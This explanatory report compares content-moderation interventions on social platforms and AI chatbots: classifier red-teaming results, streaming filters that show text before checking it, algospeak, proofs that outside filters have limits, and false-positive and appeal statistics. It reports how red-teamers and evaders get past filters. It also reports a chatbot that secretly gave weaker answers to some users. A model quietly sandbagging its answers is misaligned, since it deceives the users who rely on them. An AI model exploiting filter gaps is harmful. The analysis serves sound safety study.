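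The test conditions changed as well. The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the single classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because the 2025 paper found that the filters provide most of the protection. That paper's test of separate safeguards supports them, because refusal training lowered the attack success rate only from 16% to 14%. But the test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a later model may refuse more on its own. For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed participants sample questions with the marking schemes. These changes probably made attacks more effective, which would make the newer designs look weaker than they are. Randomly assigning the same red-teamers to different filters on one model would remove most of these doubts.

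The time spent finding these methods follows a similar pattern, though the numbers are again small. Four of the 13 methods that defeated the older pair got answers to all eight questions, and people reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. Only one method did this against the single classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the reward programme found one that worked against the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Their success is a good reason to be careful with the final system's record. In about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, participants found one serious failure, which took 30 hours, and no method that got answers to all eight questions.

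A filter can also correctly flag an answer and still fail to keep harmful text from reaching the user. One report in the 2025 programme at first appeared to contain answers to every question. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, after the streaming filter had flagged the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could defeat the safeguards, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

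### Checking before or after display

Some services deliberately do what that bug did by accident and show text before checking it. Microsoft and AWS normally hold each chunk of an answer until they have checked it, but developers can choose a faster mode that displays text first. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to a chatbot, checks the whole answer before returning it unless the developer turns on streaming. With streaming on, its default is the opposite of Microsoft's and AWS's, and the user receives each chunk before the check runs unless the developer changes a second setting, according to Nvidia's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. A chunk is 200 tokens by default, or around 150 English words.

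NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* is inconsistent about what its filter does. It tells developers that checking each chunk keeps unsafe content from being exposed, but also warns that objectionable text may already have reached the user and that developers are responsible for dealing with it. The warning accurately describes the default behavior.

Microsoft at first offered its faster mode as a preview to customers approved for modified filters. Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists the mode as available to all customers. It recommends checking text before displaying it for public chatbots in regulated industries, but says displaying text first may suit uses such as internal programming tools and creative writing assistants.

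Slow answers give developers a reason to choose the faster filter mode. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a popular programming toolkit, addresses complaints that answers from Microsoft's service arrive slowly and in big chunks. One solution it passes on from users is to switch to that mode. The page describes the delay as a technical fault, so a developer who follows the advice may not realise that answers will no longer be checked before they are displayed.

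Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the service returns the answer unfiltered. The response contains an error message, but the application has to check for it. This keeps a customer-service chatbot running during a fault, but for a chatbot that can explain how to make a nerve agent, refusing to answer until the filter recovers would be safer.

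In its guide for developers, OpenAI describes holding back an answer when it suspects the user of breaking its policies, so most users don't wait. If extra checks find nothing wrong, the answer begins to appear. Otherwise, the user sees none of it. This approach has the same weakness as a forum that holds posts only from members it distrusts, because it depends on suspecting the right people before they get what they want.

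### Taking back displayed text

In the faster modes, text can reach the screen before the filter flags it. Microsoft's service then sends the application the range of characters that broke a rule, so that the application can delete them. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the words start to appear before the service detects protected text and stops the stream. The flagged range is about 1,000 characters long. In its troubleshooting advice, Microsoft treats the brief appearance of such text as normal for this mode.

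When a filter blocks an answer partway through, the application's developer has to write the code that removes the text already on the screen. Nvidia's filter ends the stream with an error and leaves that text to the developer. One chatbot may therefore remove a blocked answer while another with the same filter leaves the first half on the screen. AWS's filter doesn't support masking sensitive information, such as phone numbers, in its faster mode.

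None of these guides gives figures for how often applications withdraw displayed text, or how often users then ask again or go to another chatbot. These rates hardly matter for lyrics, but for a dangerous recipe they affect how much harm the cut-off prevents.

### How users have reacted to cut-offs

The interface documented in Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* used to give applications no explanation when a filter ended an answer, so developers had to write their own message for the user. Anthropic now supplies a category and a short explanation.

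In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as the general-use configuration of a new model, with extra safeguards against high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026). When a filter is triggered, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the filters to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

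According to early company data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from the December trial, because a session may contain many requests and Fable 5's filters covered more subjects. Interconnects also reported that examples of oversensitive filtering were spreading online and that users could find it frustrating. These examples show that the problem existed but not how common it was, because people rarely post about the answers that went through.

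Users reacted more strongly to safeguards they couldn't see. Fable 5 secretly gave weaker help to some people developing advanced AI models. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic apologised two days after the launch. Anthropic then made the switch to the weaker model visible. The critics may have objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, so the episode doesn't show that people accept a cut-off once a company announces it. But hidden filters can mislead users, who may take a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work.

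Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened the filters. By 1 July, it had added a classifier after one method of getting round the safeguards prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the classifier blocked that method in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that method, and new ones may get through more often. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results, should now trigger far fewer fallbacks. The filters still block some work that could serve either research or weapons, including virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

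A more accurate classifier won't solve every case, because security professionals who break into systems with the owner's permission can make requests that look just like a criminal's. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. It expected to block such requests on Fable 5 until it could limit access to people it had reason to trust. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept most of these restrictions but allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

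OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests that users whose request was blocked, but is allowed under OpenAI's rules, try again with a narrower scope and leave out unnecessary details. It also says that a notice about an extra check doesn't mean the person has broken a rule. The advice makes the block work a little like a reconsider prompt, except that the user can't go ahead with the original request. OpenAI doesn't give figures for how many people follow the advice, or how many of those get a useful answer.

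Companies could measure these reactions without weakening their filters. The Facebook study of deleted comments compared people just above and just below a threshold, and the same method would work for chatbot users whose answers narrowly passed or failed a check. The December trial couldn't provide this evidence because the system never interrupted anyone.

### What outsiders can verify

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test some of what a company says about its filters by sending harmless chemistry questions, counting how many answers stop early and measuring the delay. Anthropic's interface makes the counting easier because it marks answers cut off by its filters separately from the model's own refusals. Developers can also check whether text from Microsoft's or Nvidia's software reaches the screen before the filter has judged it.

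Outsiders can't check the flag rate on real traffic, because only Anthropic has the conversations. Everyone who wrote the 2026 paper works at Anthropic, as did most of those who wrote the 2025 paper. The 2025 paper also leaves out some design details for security reasons. Outside groups did take part in the attacks. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, supported the red-teaming, and Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions. But their paper doesn't give those groups' results separately, so readers can't compare them with Anthropic's.

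How often a filter misses harmful text is the hardest thing for an outsider to measure. Testing for misses means repeatedly asking for dangerous information, and OpenAI warns that organisations that keep sending high-risk requests can lose access to its models. A researcher who gets an alarming answer also needs an expert to judge whether it would work, and can't safely publish it for others to check.

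## How do people get round each kind of intervention?

Evaders probably learn the most from a block during writing. They find out at once that a text was blocked, and they can try another version before anyone has seen the first. No experiment has compared evasion under a block with evasion under removal afterwards, so this conclusion is based on how the two work and on separate evidence about each.

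### Complying, ignoring and disguising

Someone whose text triggers an intervention can comply by dropping the message or making it acceptable. They can ignore the intervention if it allows that. Or they can disguise the message so that readers still understand it but the classifier doesn't detect it.

How people get round an intervention depends partly on which options the platform leaves open. People can ignore a reconsider prompt, so they have little reason to disguise anything. In the experiment by Katsaros and colleagues, Twitter users sent most prompted replies unchanged, and disguised or abbreviated a swear word in only about 6%. A block stops the message, so anyone still determined to send it must disguise it or go elsewhere. OpenWeb's prompt fell between the two because sites could still reject an unchanged comment, and some users reposted their comments to get round the prompt.

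### What a writer learns from each intervention

| Intervention | What the writer learns | When | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsider prompt | The text may be offensive | Before posting | None, since they can post anyway |
| Block with a message | The text broke a particular rule | Before posting | A few seconds |
| Hold | Whether a moderator approved the text | Often hours later | The wait |
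| Removal with an explanation | The text broke a particular rule | Minutes to days after posting | The post, and perhaps a suspension |
| Silent removal | Nothing, unless they notice | Perhaps never | The post |
| Chatbot cut-off | The answer failed a check | Within seconds | The rest of the answer |

Suppose each new version of a banned message has a 20% chance of getting through, and that attempts are independent. Someone who tries ten versions has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10). With a block, ten attempts might take five minutes. If moderators remove each post after a day and the writer waits for the result before trying again, ten attempts take ten days, and their account may be suspended before then. Real evaders may do better because they can learn from each failure.

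But nobody else reads the nine versions that a block stops, whereas removal leaves each of them in public for a day. Blocking therefore protects readers better until one version succeeds, though it also lets the evader learn faster. A platform could slow that learning by limiting repeated attempts, but the limit would also affect someone struggling with an unfamiliar formatting rule.

Silent removal gives evaders the least information, but it is also the least helpful to people who broke a rule by accident. Reddit users often don't know that moderators have removed their post, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out, and may carry on as if it had succeeded. These users have no reason to look for a way round the rule or to learn it.

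### Does explaining a rule help honest writers or evaders?

Most of the evidence favours explaining removals to users. Reddit users who received a reason for a removal had fewer posts removed later. Katsaros and colleagues cite a similar 2019 finding by Tyler and others that people who were taught about a platform's rules in the week after a removal were less likely to have more posts removed.

Successful evasion also reduces removals, so reports from readers are a better test. A person can recognise an insult that software has missed. Reports fell overall in the Post Guidance trial on Reddit, which is evidence against a large increase in disguised abuse, though many of the rules had nothing to do with abuse.

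The results were less reassuring in communities with more than seven rules. Compared with its effect in other communities, Post Guidance increased reports there by 46.5% but surviving posts by only 11.0%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that there were more posts to report, and that moderators accepted some borderline posts that readers didn't. The extra posts can explain only part of the increase in reports, and either borderline posts or evasion could explain the rest. In communities that had relied heavily on AutoModerator, the two increases were almost equal (22.0% and 20.3%), so the extra posts may be the whole explanation there. Moderator removals rose by 17.7% among people who submitted a post, but Post Guidance changed who submitted one, so this rise doesn't show whether people were evading the rules.

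Frequent offenders aren't always determined ones either. On Twitter, they cancelled their first prompted reply as often as occasional offenders did. But the experiment counted offences without recording motives, and some people may know the rule and think it shouldn't apply to them. Katsaros and colleagues cite research in which people considered harassment more justified when its target had done something wrong, and they note that a user answering an insult may see the prompt as an obstacle to self-defence. Explaining the rule won't do much to change that user's mind.

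The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to platforms keeping their rules secret to prevent cheating. It argues that a good computer security system works even if an adversary understands it, and that secrecy leaves honest creators guessing why their work disappeared. That security standard is hard for content moderation to meet, because a list of banned words becomes much less useful once people know what is on it.

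A platform can compromise by naming the rule without revealing what triggered the software. "No personal attacks" may be enough for someone who wants to comply, while an evader would gain more from knowing which word raised the score. However, honest users of drafting tools have complained about warnings that didn't identify the problem. The platform might as well explain everything when the problem is a missing question mark, but it has more reason to withhold details about threats.

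### Altered hashtags on Instagram

The best-known evidence of evasion after moderation comes from communities that promote eating disorders. Instagram stopped returning search results for some of their hashtags, a milder step than deleting the posts. Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered spellings of the restricted tags. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts under the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

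The university's headline claim that banning words "makes it worse" goes further than the comparison supports. The people most committed to a community are the most likely to learn its new tags, so posts under those tags could be more disturbing even if the restriction didn't change anyone's state of mind. The restriction may also have kept out people who would have found the community through an ordinary search.

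Users later went beyond altered spellings. Gerrard (2018), in *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, describes people who avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether. Software that looks only for suspicious words has little to detect in such posts, but the posts are also harder for strangers to find by searching.

A platform isn't necessarily better off without a restriction just because some people evade it. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) examined discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. People expressed concerns and sought support in similar ways on all three, but weaker moderation, as on Twitter/X, allowed toxic echo chambers that amplified pro-anorexia messages. The platforms differ in many other ways, so moderation may not explain the whole contrast.

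Chancellor's team suggested leaving the terms searchable while showing links to organisations that offer help, or recommending recovery-related terms in the search box. Like a reconsider prompt, these measures leave people free to continue, which gives them less reason to invent a new tag. The study didn't test these proposals.

### People who disguise harmless speech

"Algospeak" is language that people alter to avoid moderation software while keeping it understandable to their audience. A common example is "le$bean" for "lesbian". The word "lesbian" breaks no rule, but some TikTok users expect the software to treat it as a violation.

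Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators about algospeak. Most tried to anticipate how the algorithm would interpret their videos, and used algospeak to avoid moderation they considered unjustified while making sure their intended audience could still find them. They described the moderation as random, inaccurate, blind to context and biased against marginalised communities. The interviews can explain why people use algospeak, but they can't show how common it is or how many of the videos TikTok would have removed.

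*They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (Calhoun and Fawcett, 2023) found that TikTok creators most often altered words about race, gender and sexuality. In an interview for *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), Calhoun said people of all backgrounds censor themselves, but the fear of suppression is strongest in marginalised groups. TikTok publishes no statistics that would let anyone check whether those groups are right to worry more.

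Fear of removal can also change a text before any moderator or classifier has seen it. But writers don't get the specific feedback that a prompt would give, so they guess, and may change words that the platform would have allowed.

One creator quoted in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* began using coded words for sex and parts of the body after the platform flagged videos on innocent health topics. Klug, one of the researchers who interviewed the 19 creators, explains in the same article that TikTok soon starts detecting a new spelling and people move on to another. If a platform starts treating a code word as suspicious, it may also flag harmless health videos whose creators adopted the word to avoid being flagged.

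Larger studies have begun to supplement the interviews. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 TikTok users. They note that people may also disguise words to limit which users understand them, so a count of altered words would overstate how often people evade software.

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured the practice in the captions of more than 200,000 film-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels. Zhao used AI to find altered terms and two commercial programs to detect sensitive text. Most of the channels are also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, so some of the YouTube captions may reflect what their creators expected from Douyin's moderation. The sample also covers only one genre, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users disguise what they write.

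### How much disguise can readers follow?

A disguise that gets past moderation software is of limited use on a social platform if readers can't understand it either. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested this trade-off with 20 false statements about Covid. They disguised each statement in seven ways and at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of its words, which produced 700 versions. They then had seven language models classify each version as misinformation or not and, in a separate test, recover the altered words.

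Heavier disguise generally made the statements harder both to detect and to understand. The disguise that needed the fewest changes got half of the statements past GPT-4o-mini's detection after an average of 2.7 words were altered. But when only one word was altered this way, the model could recover it in just 40% of cases. With another kind of disguise, the model could recover most words at every level of disguise, but it still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest level.

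No people took part, and this matters because members of a community learn its codes and share its jokes, so they can probably follow disguises that would defeat a model reading one sentence on its own. Fillies and colleagues expect the limit to depend on how much context people share. A private group could then keep using a heavy disguise, while someone using it to reach the general public would lose much of the audience.

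The researchers also altered the words in order of how much each had contributed to an earlier GPT-4o verdict, starting with the highest. An ordinary evader wouldn't know that order, but detailed feedback from a platform could help them work it out. This is another reason to explain the rule without revealing the score.

### Attackers and chatbot filters

People who attack chatbots adapt as well. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes how attackers keep finding new ways round the safeguards and companies quickly patch them. Companies can do this quickly because they can change a filter without retraining the whole model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

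A cut-off gives an attacker the same quick feedback as a block on a social platform. A few of Anthropic's red-teamers did succeed by persisting. The provider can also learn from the attempts, because they all pass through its servers, but it can train the next filter only on those it recognises.

The more heavily someone disguises a harmful post, the fewer people will understand it. Someone sending a disguised request to a chatbot mostly avoids this problem, because only the model has to understand it. The request may get past a filter if it is written in a form that the model can interpret and the filter can't.

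### Theoretical limits of outside filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a mathematical result based on this difference in ability. They considered a filter that checks prompts, runs much faster than the model and can't see the model's internal workings. They also assumed that harmless prompts are varied and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to set but take a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

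Under these assumptions, a model can exist for which certain harmful prompts are indistinguishable from harmless ones to any such filter. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle on which the proof depends, and the filter doesn't. "Indistinguishable" has a precise meaning here:

P(filter flags a harmful prompt of this kind) ≈ P(filter flags a harmless prompt)

The filter's recall on these prompts is therefore about the same as its false positive rate. If it flags 1% of harmless prompts, it catches about 1% of the harmful ones. To catch 90%, it would have to block about 90% of harmless prompts.

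The result shows that no fast outside filter can protect every possible model. The proof relies on a model that the researchers constructed, and they concede that its behaviour may seem contrived. The result doesn't show that a particular filter fails on a particular chatbot, so Quanta Magazine goes too far in concluding that there will always be a way through. In the version published the following year, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply that an outside body may have to filter models it can't inspect, so its filter would need to work on all of them. They conclude that auditors should have access to a model's internals. This is a good argument when a regulator does the filtering, but it has less force when a company guards its own model and can study it.

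The researchers also proved that a filter that reads answers can fail to tell harmful ones from safe ones even if it uses more computation than the model. But the proof depends on a kind of harm that neither the filter nor the model can measure directly, because it emerges only from an answer's long-term effects. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

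Checking the answer as well as the request can help, because a disguised request for weapon instructions may pass the input check. If the answer contains those instructions in plain language, a streaming filter may still stop it. The result on prompts doesn't cover probes that read a chatbot's activations, because they have access to its internal workings, but this doesn't prove that probes are secure.

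*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that outside filters must decide quickly and with little computation, while the model can reason at length. This gap is wider for a streaming filter, which has to keep pace with the text, than for a review of the complete answer, which can use a slower and more capable classifier.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden answer and allow every permitted one only if the rule it enforces is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on any program that would eventually do something harmful when run is not. A filter that blocked every such program would also have to block infinitely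 many harmless ones.

An infinite number of errors can still be a tiny share of ordinary use, so Amer and colleagues don't conclude that filters are ineffective. Limiting the length of answers also makes a perfect filter possible in principle, though the work of Ball and colleagues suggests it might take too much computation to run. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules based on meaning or effect include a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker. They think checking actions is more promising for agents, because software that can observe and stop every action can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions, however the agent's instructions were worded.

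## How much harmless text is caught, and what does a mistake cost?

When harmful messages are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless messages than harmful ones. The effect of these mistakes depends on what the operator does next. Mistakenly asking a writer to reconsider delays them by a few seconds, while a mistaken removal can lose them most of their readers. Platforms publish figures on the removals they reverse, but these leave out the harmless comments that people abandon after a prompt.

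### Why rarity matters

Suppose a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% reads a million messages. If 1% of the messages are harmful, it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful ones and 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so 48% of its flags are right. If only 0.1% are harmful, it flags 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, and 8% of its flags are right. If *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, then:

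precision = recall × *p* ÷ (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

Some kinds of content on large platforms are as rare as in the second case. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity, and at 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier above would need a false positive rate of 0.01%, one hundredth of the rate above, for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

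Meta reports that 91% of its removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. The mistaken removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). But people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

Meta estimates precision by having people check samples of removed content against its rules (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). This measures how often those reviewers agree with the original decisions. It can't show whether the rules are reasonable or how much harmful content stayed up.

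A platform can also make fewer mistakes by removing less. After Meta loosened its rules in early 2025, it announced that it had halved its mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that removals had fallen overall, while violent content, bullying and harassment had increased on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* then reported that US mistakes had fallen by more than 75%. Neither figure proves that decisions became more accurate, because halving removals at the same precision also halves mistakes.

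Requests for dangerous information may be far rarer than nudity on Facebook. Anthropic's latest filter flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If 10 of the million asked for help with weapons and the filter caught them all, 490 of its 500 flags would be wrong, even though it would let through more than 99.9% of harmless requests.

### What one mistake costs

Suppose Priya writes "I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends" to a friend who has already seen a film, and a classifier flags it as a threat. If the platform asks her to reconsider, she can dismiss the prompt in a few seconds. If it blocks the comment, she has to reword the joke or drop it. If a moderator has to approve the comment, her friend may not see it until hours later, when the conversation has moved on. If the platform publishes the comment and then removes it, Priya has to notice, complain and wait for an answer,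 perhaps with a violation on her account in the meantime.

How long a wrongly removed post stays down depends partly on where its owner appeals. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a median of 0.9 hours for decisions on complaints from the owners of Facebook and Instagram content and accounts. Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, took 65 days on average, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), and its decisions aren't binding. Facebook posts typically receive half of their engagement within three hours, so a post that returns after 65 days has lost nearly all of its audience.

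If Priya asks a chatbot for a murder scene for her novel and a filter stops the answer midway, no other user sees the mistake and she can rephrase her request at once. But she can't override the filter as she could a prompt. A partial answer can also be worse than no answer, as in the bleach example.

### When is it worth acting?

An operator can turn these costs into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a text is harmful, *B* the benefit of stopping a harmful text and *C* the cost of acting on a harmless one. Acting brings an average benefit of *p* × *B* and an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, so it is worthwhile when:

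*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*)

The values that follow are invented. If a mistaken prompt costs 1 and stopping a harmful text is worth 20, the operator should show a prompt whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. If a mistaken removal costs 20 and the benefit is again 20, the threshold for removal is 50%. For the million messages above, acting on every flag gives these results:

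| | 1% of messages harmful | 0.1% of messages harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 9,000 | 900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |
| Net benefit of prompts | 170,100 | 8,010 |
| Net benefit of removals | −18,000 | −181,800 |

The flags that are good enough for prompting writers would do more harm than good if used to remove posts. An operator who removes posts automatically should therefore act only on the higher scores.

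However, these values hold only if a prompt always stops a harmful message. Twitter's prompt stopped about one in six offensive replies. At that rate, the average benefit would fall from 20 to about 3.3 and the threshold would rise from 5% to 23%. Prompts would then no longer be worthwhile where only 0.1% of messages are harmful. Late removal also brings less benefit. If it prevents only a quarter of the views, *B* falls from 20 to 5 and the threshold rises from 50% to 80%.

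Very serious harm lowers the threshold, which is the share of flags that must be correct for a filter to be worth running. If cutting off a harmless answer does 20 units of harm and stopping instructions for a weapon prevents 2,000, the threshold is about 1%, so a weapons filter would be worth running even if 98% of its flags were wrong.

The rule requires the actual probability that a text is harmful, and a classifier's score often isn't that probability. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and it gives a post a score of 0.9. In the training data, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1 that the text was harmful. If only 1% of real posts are harmful, the odds are 99 times lower, at 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. An operator who read the score as a 90% chance of harm would remove a post that is probably harmless.

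### Who gets caught by mistake

Classifiers mistake harmless text for harmful text more often in some dialects than in others. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. These classifiers tended to predict abuse substantially more often in tweets written in African American English than in Standard American English.

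Part of the bias comes from the people who label the training data. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was in were significantly less likely to call it offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

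The problem persists in newer tests. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a popular toxicity model scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in Standard American English. Ghimire argues that applying a single, seemingly neutral threshold to everyone then turns the biased scores into discrimination. In the million-message example, raising a group's false positive rate from 1% to 2% would double its mistaken flags and lower precision for its messages from 48% to 31%.

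Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to show pride or friendship, are even harder. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn and Morstatter, 2024) tested models on sentences built from 109 templates in which LGBTQ+ slurs were not derogatory. Models tended to flag the sentences as harmful anyway when the writers were gender-queer.

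Members of a targeted group often disagree about posts containing slurs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing a slur against their own group. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.06 for the n-word to 0.21 for the b-word. A platform that asked one member of each group to judge every case would therefore get different answers depending on whom it chose.

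In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then tested eight AI systems, four of them built for moderation, on the same 300 posts. On a similar scale, the systems' agreement with the annotators' majority verdict ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and nearly all did worse than chance on the n-word. Some of this is unsurprising, since a majority verdict means less when the annotators barely agree. But that disagreement doesn't explain why WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Its developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots, so it is a poor choice for a social platform.

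Explaining reclaimed slurs to the systems improved some of them, but not always by making them better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's instructions saying that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, much as if they had raised the threshold for flagging any post. This protects more harmless posts but makes the system more likely to miss real abuse.

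Filters that check requests to image generators have similar problems. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that one safeguard censored 44% of harmless prompts in African American English, compared with about 20% in standard English. Another filter missed slightly more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English. Dialect speakers can therefore get more interruptions and less protection, and moving a single threshold would reduce one problem only by making the other worse.

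Friendly insults can also be flagged by mistake. The Week's *Twitter will ask users to 'reconsider' mean replies they 'might regret later'* reports that Twitter's early prompts sometimes failed to distinguish offensive replies from sarcasm and friendly banter. Twitter later considered the relationship between the two people, since people who follow and often reply to each other probably know better what tone is welcome.

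This makes Twitter's 95% precision less certain than it looks. Katsaros and colleagues say that the annotators who checked the classifier saw each reply and the tweet it answered, but don't mention showing them anything about the relationship between the two users. An annotator who sees one user call another "you absolute clown" can't easily tell that the two are sisters. Katsaros and colleagues also acknowledge that many people could find a reply inoffensive even if several annotators had called it toxic.

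### Appeals and reinstatements

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove their content or suspend their account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. The reversals are a success for users' rights, as the Commission says, but most of them probably also mean that the platform's first decision was wrong.

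Facebook's figures for the EU in the first half of 2025 show large differences between rules:

| Rule | Removals | Complaints | Restored after a complaint | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 312,166 | 54,020 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 120,055 | 19,443 | 16% |
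| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% |
| All rules | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |

The 35% isn't an error rate, because people complained about fewer than one removal in ten, presumably those they thought most unfair. Some complaints and restorations also concern content that Facebook removed in an earlier period. Meta warns that some restored content wasn't removed by mistake, and that some mistaken removals aren't reversed.

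Facebook restored only 3.3% of removals after a complaint, but the share removed by mistake is probably higher. If the precision of about 90% that Meta later reported worldwide had applied here, about 2.4 million of the removals would have been wrong, three times as many as Facebook restored after a complaint. The comparison is rough because the periods and regions differ, but it suggests that most people whose posts Facebook wrongly removes don't get them back by complaining.

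Automation may explain some of the differences between rules. Software made 94% of the nudity removals but only 15% of those for bullying. But it also made about half of the removals for hateful conduct, and Facebook restored the smallest share of those.

The language of a post also seems to matter. Facebook later restored 23.1% of the Italian content it had removed automatically, 20.6% of the Spanish, 10.7% of the English and 5.9% of the Slovenian. The classifiers may be worse in Italian than in English, or Italians may complain more often.

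Independent reviewers overturn platforms' decisions more often, but they see far fewer cases. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed nearly 600 removals from several platforms and disagreed with 52% of them. For hate speech, it overturned 35 of 77. It also disagreed with 63% of the decisions to leave reported content up, so platforms can remove too much and too little at the same time. People who take a dispute this far probably have stronger cases than most, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary decisions.

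Many more users won without any review. In 72% of its decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Counting those rulings as moderation errors would be a mistake.

Tumblr users in the EU won 43% of appeals in the first half of 2025 and lost 39%, according to Automattic's *Report Appeals*. The rest were duplicates, and excluding them raises the success rate to 52%. But Tumblr counts any change to the decision as a successful appeal, so its rate can't be compared directly with Facebook's 35%.

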